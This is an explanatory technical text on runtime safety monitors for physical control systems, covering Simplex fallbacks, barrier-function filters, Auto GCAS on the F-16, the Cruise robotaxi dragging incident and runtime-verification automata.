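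An alternative to Simplex is to have separately written controllers vote. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, reproduces a calculation against voting. It models a program's reliability as e^(−C/E), where C is the program's complexity and E is the development effort. With C = 1 and E = 10, one program has a reliability of 0.90. Three programs that each get a third of the effort and vote by majority reach only 0.83, even if their mistakes are independent. With ten times the total effort, the three programs do better, at 0.997 against 0.990. The case for Simplex is that most projects cannot put in that much effort, whereas a simple fallback needs little effort to become reliable.

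Sha's group also built a public demonstration that let people upload their own software to keep a real pendulum upright. People could plant bugs in the software, and the system would detect that control was getting worse and take over before the pendulum fell.

Sha points out that, for Simplex to work, faults in the main controller must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the decision module, and the fallback must always get processor time when it needs it. Simplex also doesn't handle hardware failures. The 777 relies on separate, redundant computers for those.

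### Finding the recoverable set

The decision module needs a description of the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. For the vehicle and the wall, one inequality describes this set. For systems with more variables, engineers need a way to prove that the state cannot leave a candidate set while the fallback controller is running.

One way to show that a set of states is recoverable is to find a Lyapunov function, a function V that assigns each state a number, rather like an energy, that falls over time under the fallback controller. Because V never rises, a system that starts in the set of states with V ≤ c, for some level c, stays in that set. If every state in the set is allowed, the set is recoverable.

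Hobbs and colleagues work through a small case. Let x₁ be an object's distance from its target and x₂ its velocity, and let the rule require both to stay between −1 and 1. The fallback applies an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂, which pulls the object back and damps its motion. A suitable Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

Under the fallback, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the square of allowed states. An object at x₁ = 0.9 with velocity 0.9 obeys the rule, but its V is about 2, and it overshoots the limit before the fallback can turn it round. An object at rest at x₁ = 0.95 is also just outside the ellipse, with V = 1.08, but the fallback would easily bring it back, so a monitor that relies on the ellipse will sometimes step in unnecessarily.

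Sha's original method searched for the largest such ellipse, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, that fits inside the limits. Efficient algorithms can do this when the dynamics are linear, or nearly linear in each region of operation. Foo adds that for chemical plants, which often lack a precise model, engineers may have to find the recoverable set by experiment.

Lyapunov functions suit systems that settle at a target, but some systems never settle. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues study a water tank whose level keeps rising and falling as a pump fills it and a valve drains it. Instead of a Lyapunov function, they use a barrier certificate, a function B that is positive in every catastrophic state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the fallback is in control. A system that starts with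 B ≤ 0 therefore cannot reach a catastrophic state. Yang and colleagues find B with an optimisation program and verify it with a separate logic solver, because numerical errors in the optimisation could otherwise produce a false proof.

Both methods become difficult as the number of variables grows. Instead of using a formula, the monitor can then simulate the fallback from the current state. The state is recoverable if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in something the system can keep doing indefinitely, such as standing still for a car or circling safely for an aeroplane. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better in changing surroundings, because engineers only have to update its inputs. But every check takes computing time, and the longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more the result is distorted by noise and by errors in the model.

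### Testing every state before the next check

The monitor checks the machine at intervals, so the main controller might take the machine from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one between checks. Yang and colleagues therefore compute all the states that the machine could reach under the current command before the next check. The main controller keeps control only if none of these states is catastrophic and every state possible at the next check is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately.

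This provably works because the machine starts in a recoverable state, and each successful test guarantees a safe interval that ends in another recoverable state. When a test fails, the machine is still in a recoverable state, because the previous test guaranteed it, so the fallback can take over successfully.

The 14.3 metres in the braking example come from the same reasoning. In the worst state the vehicle can reach in 0.3 seconds, it is 3.09 metres closer to the wall and moving at 10.6 m/s, and that state has to be recoverable. If the monitor can read the controller's command, and the command is certain to stay fixed for the interval, the monitor can use the actual command in place of the worst one. With a command to hold the speed, 13 metres are enough. The extra 1.3 metres are needed when the monitor cannot read the command or the machine might not carry it out.

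The decision module also needs a rule for returning control. If it hands control back as soon as the test succeeds, the two controllers may alternate rapidly at the edge of the recoverable set, which engineers call chattering. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out actuators and be unpleasant for passengers. A latched monitor avoids chattering by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a set time passing or an operator approving the switch.

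### Filters that adjust a command

Simplex replaces the main controller's command completely, even when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. It works out which commands are safe in the present state and passes on the one closest to the main controller's. A command that is already safe goes through unchanged.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits h to shrink, but only at a limited rate:

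rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The closer h comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

For the vehicle and the wall, take h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left over if the vehicle braked fully from now on. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, the commanded acceleration. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

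u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With d = 14 m, v = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, h is 4 m and the limit is 5 × (0.4 − 1) = −3 m/s². The filter therefore requires braking at 3 m/s² or harder. If the controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter changes it to braking at 3 m/s². If the controller commands braking at 4 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. At the same speed, the limit varies with distance as follows.

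| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 24 m | 14 m | 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 14 m | 4 m | −3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

As long as h is not negative, the limit never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, because h includes the stopping distance. If h were just d, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

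A filter is gentler than Simplex but not necessarily less intrusive. With brakes that respond at once, a Simplex monitor could wait until the vehicle was just over 10 metres from the wall and then brake fully. The filter in the example starts to restrain a controller that accelerates at 2 m/s² when the vehicle is 24 metres away. A larger γ brings that point closer to the wall, but the vehicle then has to brake harder later. The formula also leaves out the 0.3-second delay. With that delay and a faulty controller, the vehicle needs 14.3 metres to stop, so at 14 metres it is already too late. In practice, the engineer has to build the delay into h as well.

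The main difficulty is finding a valid h. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an open problem for nonlinear systems with limited actuators. It adds that for some machines, finding the closest safe command becomes a hard optimisation problem, which may not be solved before the next command is due. It also lists chattering as a drawback of filters, whereas Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters as a cure for it. Both can be right, because the filter's output changes smoothly with the state in a perfect model, but near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations in the measured state can switch the constraint on and off.

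Blending, a compromise between switching and filtering, gives the fallback a larger share of the command as the system nears danger. It also gives smooth commands, but averaging two good commands can produce a bad one. If the main controller steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, the average command steers the vehicle straight into it.

### How often three filters interfere

Engineers who cannot find a formula for h can build a filter around a simulated fallback. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods by how often they leave the main controller alone.

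A backup control barrier function measures safety by the smallest margin along the fallback's simulated path. The h in the braking example is a simple case, because the vehicle's margin is smallest when it comes to rest. The method adjusts the main controller's command just enough to satisfy the barrier condition, and never has to execute the fallback.

Model predictive shielding takes its name from "shield", a common word for filters on systems that choose among discrete actions. It simulates the main controller for one update interval, followed by the fallback. The main controller stays in control if the whole simulated path is safe and ends in a safe resting place; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

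The third method, gatekeeper, runs the same simulation for many possible switching times, up to a chosen horizon. The main controller stays in charge if any of these times works. One of them is the single interval that model predictive shielding uses, so gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more. Kim and colleagues prove this. They also prove a similar result for the backup barrier function, though the result may not hold at the edge of the region where that filter is inactive.

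They also tested the methods in two simulations. In one, a robot must travel down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback is to hide in a pocket in the side wall. In the other, a car drives along a clear lane with another vehicle in the next lane. The car's fallback is to change to an empty lane beyond.

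| Method | Main controller left alone, corridor | Reached the goal, corridor | Main controller left alone, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

On the highway, the first two methods made the car change lanes unnecessarily, because they judged its safety by the lane change and gave little weight to the clear road ahead. In the corridor, they sent the robot back to its pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once, then left the pocket and reached the goal. The original version of gatekeeper needed about 11 milliseconds per decision in the corridor, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but running its simulations in parallel removed the difference.

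These results are averages over five simulated runs per scenario, and Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the paper, also helped create gatekeeper. The scenarios also suit gatekeeper, because in both a moving obstacle can temporarily block the fallback's route. Gatekeeper would gain less against a stationary wall, because if braking after one interval is too late, braking after two is also too late, unless the main controller itself slows down or turns away.

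A more serious objection to gatekeeper's extra freedom is that it gives less protection against a faulty main controller. The states that gatekeeper accepts and model predictive shielding rejects are those from which switching after one interval would fail, so the vehicle is safe there only if the main controller continues as the simulation predicted. An engineer can make that prediction for an automatic controller by running its control law, but a faulty controller may not follow its law. If the robot's main controller froze halfway down the corridor, the robot might not have time to return to the pocket. Relying on the fallback did cause needless caution in Kim and colleagues' simulations, as they argue, but that caution also provides much of the protection when a monitor is meant to guard against a faulty controller.

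### Larger recoverable sets

Another way to interfere less is to enlarge the recoverable set, which gives the main controller more room before the monitor must act. Jäger and colleagues do this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They first find an ellipse of states in which the fallback is certain to work, then use simulation with guaranteed error bounds to add states from which the robot reaches the ellipse safely. They repeat this for different path curvatures. While driving, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the sets that apply to it. Together, these sets allow more states than a single set valid for every bend would.

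The robot also has two fallback controllers, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that recovers sooner. The decision module can start with the slower one and switch to the faster one. In 1,000 simulated runs per arrangement, with a fault that reversed the steering, the monitor with both fallbacks let the robot drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before stepping in, a small gain over the 0.41 or 0.39 metres with only one.

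The monitor had to predict further ahead on the real robot than in simulation, because its equations left out wheel slip, the delay in the motors and the limits on acceleration. In the simulations above, which used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. On the real robot, a one-step prediction let the robot stray more than 5 metres in every test, and over 11 in the worst. Predicting ten steps ahead worked with either fallback alone but failed three times with both. Only a 15-step prediction (0.75 seconds) kept the robot within its limit in every configuration. The longer prediction made up for the missing effects by making the monitor step in earlier, which used up some of the room that the larger recoverable set had provided.

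*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the set by bending its shape. The method starts with an ellipse-like region around a trusted path and deforms it in small steps, accepting each step only if a computer check proves that the new region is still recoverable. In a two-dimensional example whose viability kernel is known exactly, the final region covered 83 percent of the kernel and had twice the area of the initial one. Most of that growth came from choosing a better ellipse, and the bending added only 4.7 percent.

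Berrueta and colleagues tested their monitor in simulated flights past an obstacle of uncertain size. The monitor let a drone follow a fast, risky plan, then switched it once to a cautious one. The drone reached the goal safely in all 20 trials, in 22.5 percent less time than with a backup barrier function. With an ordinary barrier function it crashed in all 20, but that function had been given an obstacle radius of 0.3 metres when the actual radius was at least 0.66 metres. The crashes therefore show the effect of a wrong assumption about the obstacle's size, and are only weak evidence of how barrier functions perform with a correct one.

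### Recovery deadlines and the time to hand over

A recoverable state guarantees that the fallback can keep the system safe, but not that it will return the system to normal operation by any particular time. Adhikary and Dey design fallback controllers that have to meet a recovery deadline. They translate the deadline into a minimum rate at which the Lyapunov function must fall:

α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/k)

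Here α is the fraction by which V must fall at each sample, and k is the number of samples before the deadline. R is the distance from the target to the farthest point of the safe operating region, and r is the distance from the target to the nearest edge of the main controller's normal operating region. If R is four times r and the deadline is 10 samples away, V must fall by 24 percent per sample. Halving the deadline to 5 samples raises this to 43 percent.

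An optimisation program then searches the fallbacks that achieve this rate for the one with the largest recoverable set. Sometimes no fallback achieves it, and the engineer has to extend the deadline or run the controller more often. The formula also treats distance as if the ellipses of V were circles. If the ellipses are long and thin, the state can still be too far from the target at the deadline even when V falls at the required rate, so the engineer should require a faster fall than the formula gives.

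The handover also takes time. Berrueta and colleagues tested their monitor on a full-size autonomous racing car, which drove an aggressive line in the rain at up to 20 m/s. They allowed half a second for the cautious controller to take over, during which the car could cover 10 metres. The monitor therefore checked the next five seconds of the main controller's planned path for the first point at which a handover would no longer leave the car in the recoverable set. In one corner that point was 1.68 seconds away, and the monitor scheduled the switch to happen in 0.75 seconds. The car made eight such recoveries in 30 minutes and returned close to the cautious line each time.

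## What the monitor does when it intervenes

The racing car's monitor could respond only by handing the steering to a cautious controller. Many machines allow milder interventions. The table lists seven, ordered roughly by how much authority they take from the main controller. It uses the warehouse robot as the example.

| Intervention | On the warehouse robot | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
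| Block a command | Discard a request to lift a crate while the robot is moving | A monitor placed on the only path from the controller to the lift |
| Limit a variable | Cap the speed at 0.5 m/s near people | The speed sensor and the motor electronics that apply the cap |
| Reduce autonomy | Let the robot drive only routes that an operator has approved | The radio link and an available operator |
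| Soft stop | Order the main controller to lower the crate and park | The main controller, its sensors, the steering and the brakes |
| Hard stop | Cut the motor power so that the brakes close | A power switch and the brakes |
| Stored manoeuvre | Back out of the aisle along the path just driven | The motors, the steering, a position estimate and a clear path |
| Full takeover | Let a fallback controller drive to a parking bay | Nearly everything except the main controller |

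Blocking suits separate actions, such as opening a gripper. It is a poor way to control motion, because a robot usually keeps following its previous steering command when the monitor discards the latest one. A speed limit makes mistakes less harmful but does not prevent them. At half the speed, the robot needs a quarter of the distance to brake. Reducing autonomy takes at least as long as the operator needs to respond, so it suits problems that develop slowly, such as a camera lens getting dirty.

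A hard stop is stronger than a soft stop but needs less equipment. On many machines, electric power holds the brakes open against a spring, so they close when the monitor cuts the power or the power fails. A soft stop is gentler on the load and can end in a better place, but it depends on the component that may be faulty. Engineers can combine the two by having the monitor order a soft stop, then a hard stop if the robot has not begun to slow in time.

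Waiting for the main controller to obey before forcing a hard stop uses up some of the safety margin. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2.5 m/s² stops within 0.2 metres. If the monitor first waits one second, the robot may travel another metre, so the monitor has to act at least 1.2 metres from the obstacle.

Engineers can verify a stored manoeuvre before the machine enters service, and it needs little computation when danger arises. Hobbs and colleagues add that human operators find a simple, familiar manoeuvre easier to trust. Some systems store several manoeuvres, and one aircraft system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine. A common approach is to keep checking all of them and start the last one that still works just before it too becomes impossible.

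Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, is an example of full takeover. RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland Makes First Real World Emergency Landing After In Flight Crisis* reports that it finds a nearby airport, communicates with air traffic control, avoids obstacles and lands, and that about 1,700 aircraft carry it. It was first activated in service on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. AIN (2026) reports that Autoland engaged automatically when the cabin pressure fell too low. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they chose to leave it engaged. Its automated radio messages still reported to controllers that the pilots were incapacitated, because the system had measured the cabin pressure, which is only indirect evidence of the pilots' condition.

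### What makes a state safe to stop in

A state is safe only if the machine can remain in it and nothing in the surroundings makes remaining there dangerous.

The first condition depends on the machine. A ground vehicle can stand still indefinitely, but an aeroplane can circle only while its engines run and its fuel lasts. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that can switch off its thrusters and drift round a nearby spacecraft on an ellipse. In their model, any such ellipse that never comes too close to the other spacecraft is a safe state, even though the drifting spacecraft never stops moving.

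The second condition depends on the situation. A car that stops at the roadside is usually safe, but one that stops on a level crossing could be hit by a train. In smoke or a flood, the passengers may need the car to keep going.

Even a stop that works as intended can harm a person who is in contact with the machine. Suppose a robot arm is pressing a worker's hand against a table. If the monitor freezes the joints, the arm keeps pressing and nobody can pull the hand free. Cutting the power may have the same effect, because the brakes lock. To free the hand, the arm has to back away a few centimetres or let people push it aside. Letting the joints go loose is safe only if the arm will not drop under its own weight. Backing away needs motor power, which a hard stop removes. It also needs a sensor that can distinguish a trapped hand from other contacts, because in some cases, such as a person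 caught under a vehicle, any movement may injure the person further.

### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The F-16 cannot stop in flight, so its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses a single stored manoeuvre to avoid the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright with its wings level, then pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target.

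The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares that path with a terrain profile from an onboard digital map. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the trigger as the instant when the predicted path touches the profile. Safety buffers added to the terrain keep the aircraft from hitting the actual ground.

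A simplified calculation shows how much height the manoeuvre needs. If speed stays constant, the height lost while pulling out of a dive is

H = (v²/g) · ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

where v is the speed, g is 9.8 m/s², θ is the angle of the dive below the horizon, n is the pull in multiples of g, and ln is the natural logarithm. At 250 m/s in a 60-degree dive, a 5 g pull takes about 750 metres. If the aircraft first spends a second rolling upright, it loses another 217 metres, for a total of about 970. In a 30-degree dive the total is only about 335 metres. A warning at a fixed height would therefore be too late in a steep dive or a nuisance in a shallow one.

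The designers also had to decide how close to the last possible moment the system should act. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. They considered that an automatic recovery within that limit would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 60-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 325 metres in 1.5 seconds.

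On 5 May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and his instructor, in another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 upright and began to pull up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

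The student told the testers in Thuloweit's account that he woke to the word "recover", was confused for about a second, and then saw the ground and pulled. The automatic manoeuvre had already started, and his pull added to it. He might conceivably have recovered alone, but he had very little time; Shapiro says in *Point of Recovery* that he was less than four seconds from death.

The design requirements had an order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, which puts the system's purpose last, was critical to its acceptance. "Do no harm" means, among other things, that the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for instance, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. "Do not interfere"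 means that the system must not activate during landing, and that the pilot can reduce the safety buffers for low flying or switch the system off.

Each of these exceptions leaves pilots unprotected in some cases, such as when a pilot faints after a subsystem fails. But pilots also lose protection if they switch the system off, and a pilot in one study during development indicated that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead them to do so.

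The tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights, and Shapiro reports no failures. If the tests resembled real emergencies, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since it entered service in 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, from late 2026, quotes an executive at the manufacturer who said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, so it has already saved more pilots than forecast.

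The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 crashes of this type. The F-35 now has a version, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit it to two more types of aircraft. Auto GCAS has an easier task than a self-driving car's monitor in one respect, because mountains do not move and an accurate map can record them in advance.

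### Stopping on a public road

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Time after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
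|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
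| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

The software was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the car either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. The software classified this frontal collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that besides mistaking the point of impact, the software failed to detect where the woman was and was wrong about the car's own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

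The intervention thus relied on the same kind of perception that had just failed. The industry calls the intervention's goal a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term means only a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash, so reaching it does not ensure minimal risk. The investigators found no broken hardware and no software failure in the narrow sense, so a check for defective components would not have helped. The wheel slip helped, although the software never identified its cause. Without the slip, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

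Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It described the defect as affecting pedestrians who are low on the ground, and said the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. Koopman, however, finds that the woman was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran her over. If so, the problem may extend beyond the situation the recall describes.

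A simpler rule would be to stay still after any collision with a person until someone has checked. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. But a car stopped in a traffic lane can be hit from behind or block an ambulance, and San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews. After a collision with a pedestrian, moving is clearly more dangerous than staying still, but this is less obvious when the car is merely unsure what to do.

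Waymo's robotaxis had that problem in the same city on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights and some of the cars stopped in the road. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the outage caused a surge of requests, staff answered some late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

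Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, 600 are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to join the queue will wait in the road for 15 minutes. Each stop may be reasonable for one car on a normal day, but a power cut affects many cars at once. Waymo planned to give its cars information about outages so that they could cross more decisively. This shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks, so safety depends more on the car's own decisions.

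### Handing control back

A monitor giving up control can be as dangerous as a monitor taking over. Cruise's car waited about a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving again. The software needed only a stationary car to begin the next manoeuvre, although nothing had established that it was safe to move.

For less serious interventions, monitors commonly use two thresholds, one to start the intervention and another to end it, which engineers call hysteresis. Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor brakes at 1.3 m/s and its speed sensor is accurate to within 0.05 m/s. If the monitor also released the brakes at 1.3 m/s, sensor noise alone could switch them on and off many times a second. Releasing them only below 0.8 m/s prevents noise from causing this chattering.

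The gap does not remove the fault, though. The cable is still loose, so the robot accelerates to 1.3 m/s again and the cycle repeats every few seconds. A well-designed monitor therefore counts its interventions and, after perhaps three in a minute, latches, keeping the robot stopped until a technician resets the monitor.

Auto GCAS continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft will clear the terrain, then immediately returns control to the pilot, because a longer climb could interfere with the flight or expose the aircraft to other dangers. The pilot can also interrupt the manoeuvre at any time. If the pilot is unconscious when the manoeuvre ends, the system keeps checking the terrain and can start another recovery.

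### What a human supervisor can do in time

The same cases show which decisions a person can make. The F-16 instructor recognised the danger and gave the right order, but he could not fly the student's aircraft. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, by which time the car had been dragging the woman for up to three seconds. In the braking example, where a faulty controller accelerates towards a wall, only 0.37 seconds remain to notice the danger, too little time for anyone to understand the scene and respond.

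Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, found the same limit in accident records when he reviewed the case for Auto GCAS in 2003. According to Shapiro, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. A louder alarm would not have helped the pilots who were unconscious.

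People are more useful once the machine is in a safe state and there is time to look. They can compare camera views, ask someone at the scene, and recognise a situation that the designers never considered. Koopman argues that Cruise's car should have needed at least a remote override before moving again. Under such a rule, the machine can stop quickly on its own, but a person takes the slower decision to restart it. The rule works only if the staff can see enough, know what they are looking for, and have authority to act.

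Monitors must also pass on what they know. Koopman finds that Cruise's remote contractors apparently knew about the dragging almost at once, but the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what happened next, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. According to the report, Cruise did not point out the dragging to the officials and relied on a video, which connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing properly. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

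The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will regulate this role for industrial machines from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery such as warehouse robots, but not ordinary road cars. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person oversee it remotely without watching it all the time. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert them to any present or impending danger that requires intervention.

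The regulation allows the supervisor to remotely order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. The supervisory function may permit these actions only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are operational. If this function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. The runway robot's rule about its radio link has a similar effect.

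Even with these requirements, a supervisor cannot replace an automatic monitor. By definition, autonomous machinery has to ensure its essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator, so a supervisor who may be looking at another screen must not be the only protection against a collision. Supervision also takes staff time. If a network fault stops a hundred robots at once and a supervisor needs two minutes to check the surroundings of each, one person will take more than three hours to restart them all.

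## Checking the order of commands and events

A monitor can check a speed limit or a stopping distance from the machine's state at a single moment, but other rules concern the order of events. Suppose the warehouse robot has an arm that puts crates on shelves. The arm must never release a crate before a force sensor has sent a single message confirming that the shelf is carrying the weight. When the command to open the gripper arrives, the arm may be in the same position whether or not the sensor has sent that message, so the monitor must remember whether the message came.

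### From a rule to an automaton

Runtime verification provides methods for building such monitors. In the usual process, as Masson describes it, engineers write the rule in a formal notation and a tool generates the monitor from it. They then instrument the system to report the relevant events, and the monitor checks their sequence while the system runs or afterwards from a log. Unlike model checking, runtime verification needs no model of the system and checks only the one actual run.

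The monitor is often a finite automaton, which has a few states and moves from one to another as events arrive. The crate rule involves three events: the arm lifts a crate, the sensor confirms support, and the gripper releases. The automaton starts in the Clear state and changes state as follows.

| Current state | After "lift" | After "confirm" | After "release" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Waiting | Clear | Clear |
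| Waiting | Waiting | Clear | Violation |

In the sequence lift, confirm, release, the automaton goes to Waiting, returns to Clear, and stays there, so the robot has followed the rule. If the arm sets the crate down, raises it again to correct its position, and releases it before a second confirmation, the sequence is lift, confirm, lift, release, and the automaton goes to Waiting, Clear, Waiting and Violation. A monitor that only checked whether a confirmation had ever arrived would have allowed this release.

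The automaton stores one bit, no matter how long the robot runs. Engineers can treat that bit as an extra system variable, which turns the rule about order into an ordinary invariant: the gripper must not open while the bit is set to Waiting.

The automaton's results depend on the accuracy of the events it receives. *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Goodloe and Pike, 2010), a survey for NASA, describes the Monitoring and Checking toolset, which separates two specifications for this reason. One defines which changes inside the program count as events, and the other states the rule in terms of those events. The first is easy to get wrong. For example, a gripper may open because of a software command, a loss of air pressure or a person pulling a manual lever. If only the software command produces a "release" event, the monitor will miss releases from the other two causes.

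### True, false and not yet known

At any moment the monitor has observed only the beginning of a run, so it needs three possible verdicts. The verdict is "false" if no continuation could make the run obey the rule, as when the robot has already dropped a crate. It is "true" if no continuation could break the rule. For example, the verdict on the rule "the robot must report its position at least once" becomes "true" with the first report. Otherwise the verdict is "not yet known". The verdict on the crate rule stays "not yet known" however many crates the robot has released correctly, as long as it can lift another.

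For some rules, a monitor can never reach a final verdict. One example is the rule that the robot must eventually set down every crate it lifts. If the robot is holding a crate, it may still set it down, so it has not yet broken the rule. If it has set down every crate, it may later lift another and never set it down. Every finite run can therefore continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that breaks it.

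Adding a deadline solves this. If the robot must set down each crate within 60 seconds, the monitor can report a violation once the 60 seconds have passed. Another approach is to write rules that refer only to the past. Goodloe and Pike explain that the usual temporal logics describe infinite runs but a monitor has only a finite one, and that many monitoring systems therefore use operators such as "previously" and "always in the past". The crate rule fits this form because it requires that, whenever the gripper releases, there has been no lift since the last confirmation.

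### What stopping the system can enforce

A monitor that detects a bad release after the gripper has opened is too late to prevent it. To enforce the rule, the monitor must receive the command before the gripper does and stop it from taking effect. The simplest way is to halt the system.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of this method for computer security, where a typical rule forbids a program to send messages after it has read a private file. His monitor sees each step that the program is about to take and can terminate the program, but it cannot know what the program would do later or could have done instead. A rule must then meet three conditions:

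- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once the beginning of a run breaks the rule, nothing later repairs it. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor cannot allow a bad beginning in the hope of a good end.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. A safety property requires that some identifiable "bad thing" never happen, though the bad thing need not be dangerous. Schneider proved that a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties. The rule that the robot must eventually set down its crate is not a safety property, so the monitor cannot enforce it by halting the robot.

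Schneider also showed that halting cannot enforce every safety property. His example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation is easy to detect, but terminating the program does not prevent it, because the person goes on waiting. The 60-second limit on holding a crate has the same problem, because a robot stopped at second 59 will still be holding the crate when the limit passes. If a rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

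This matters more for machines than for programs, because much of what happens around a machine is outside the monitor's control. The monitor can block a command to the gripper, but it can only observe a person walking into the aisle or a crate slipping.

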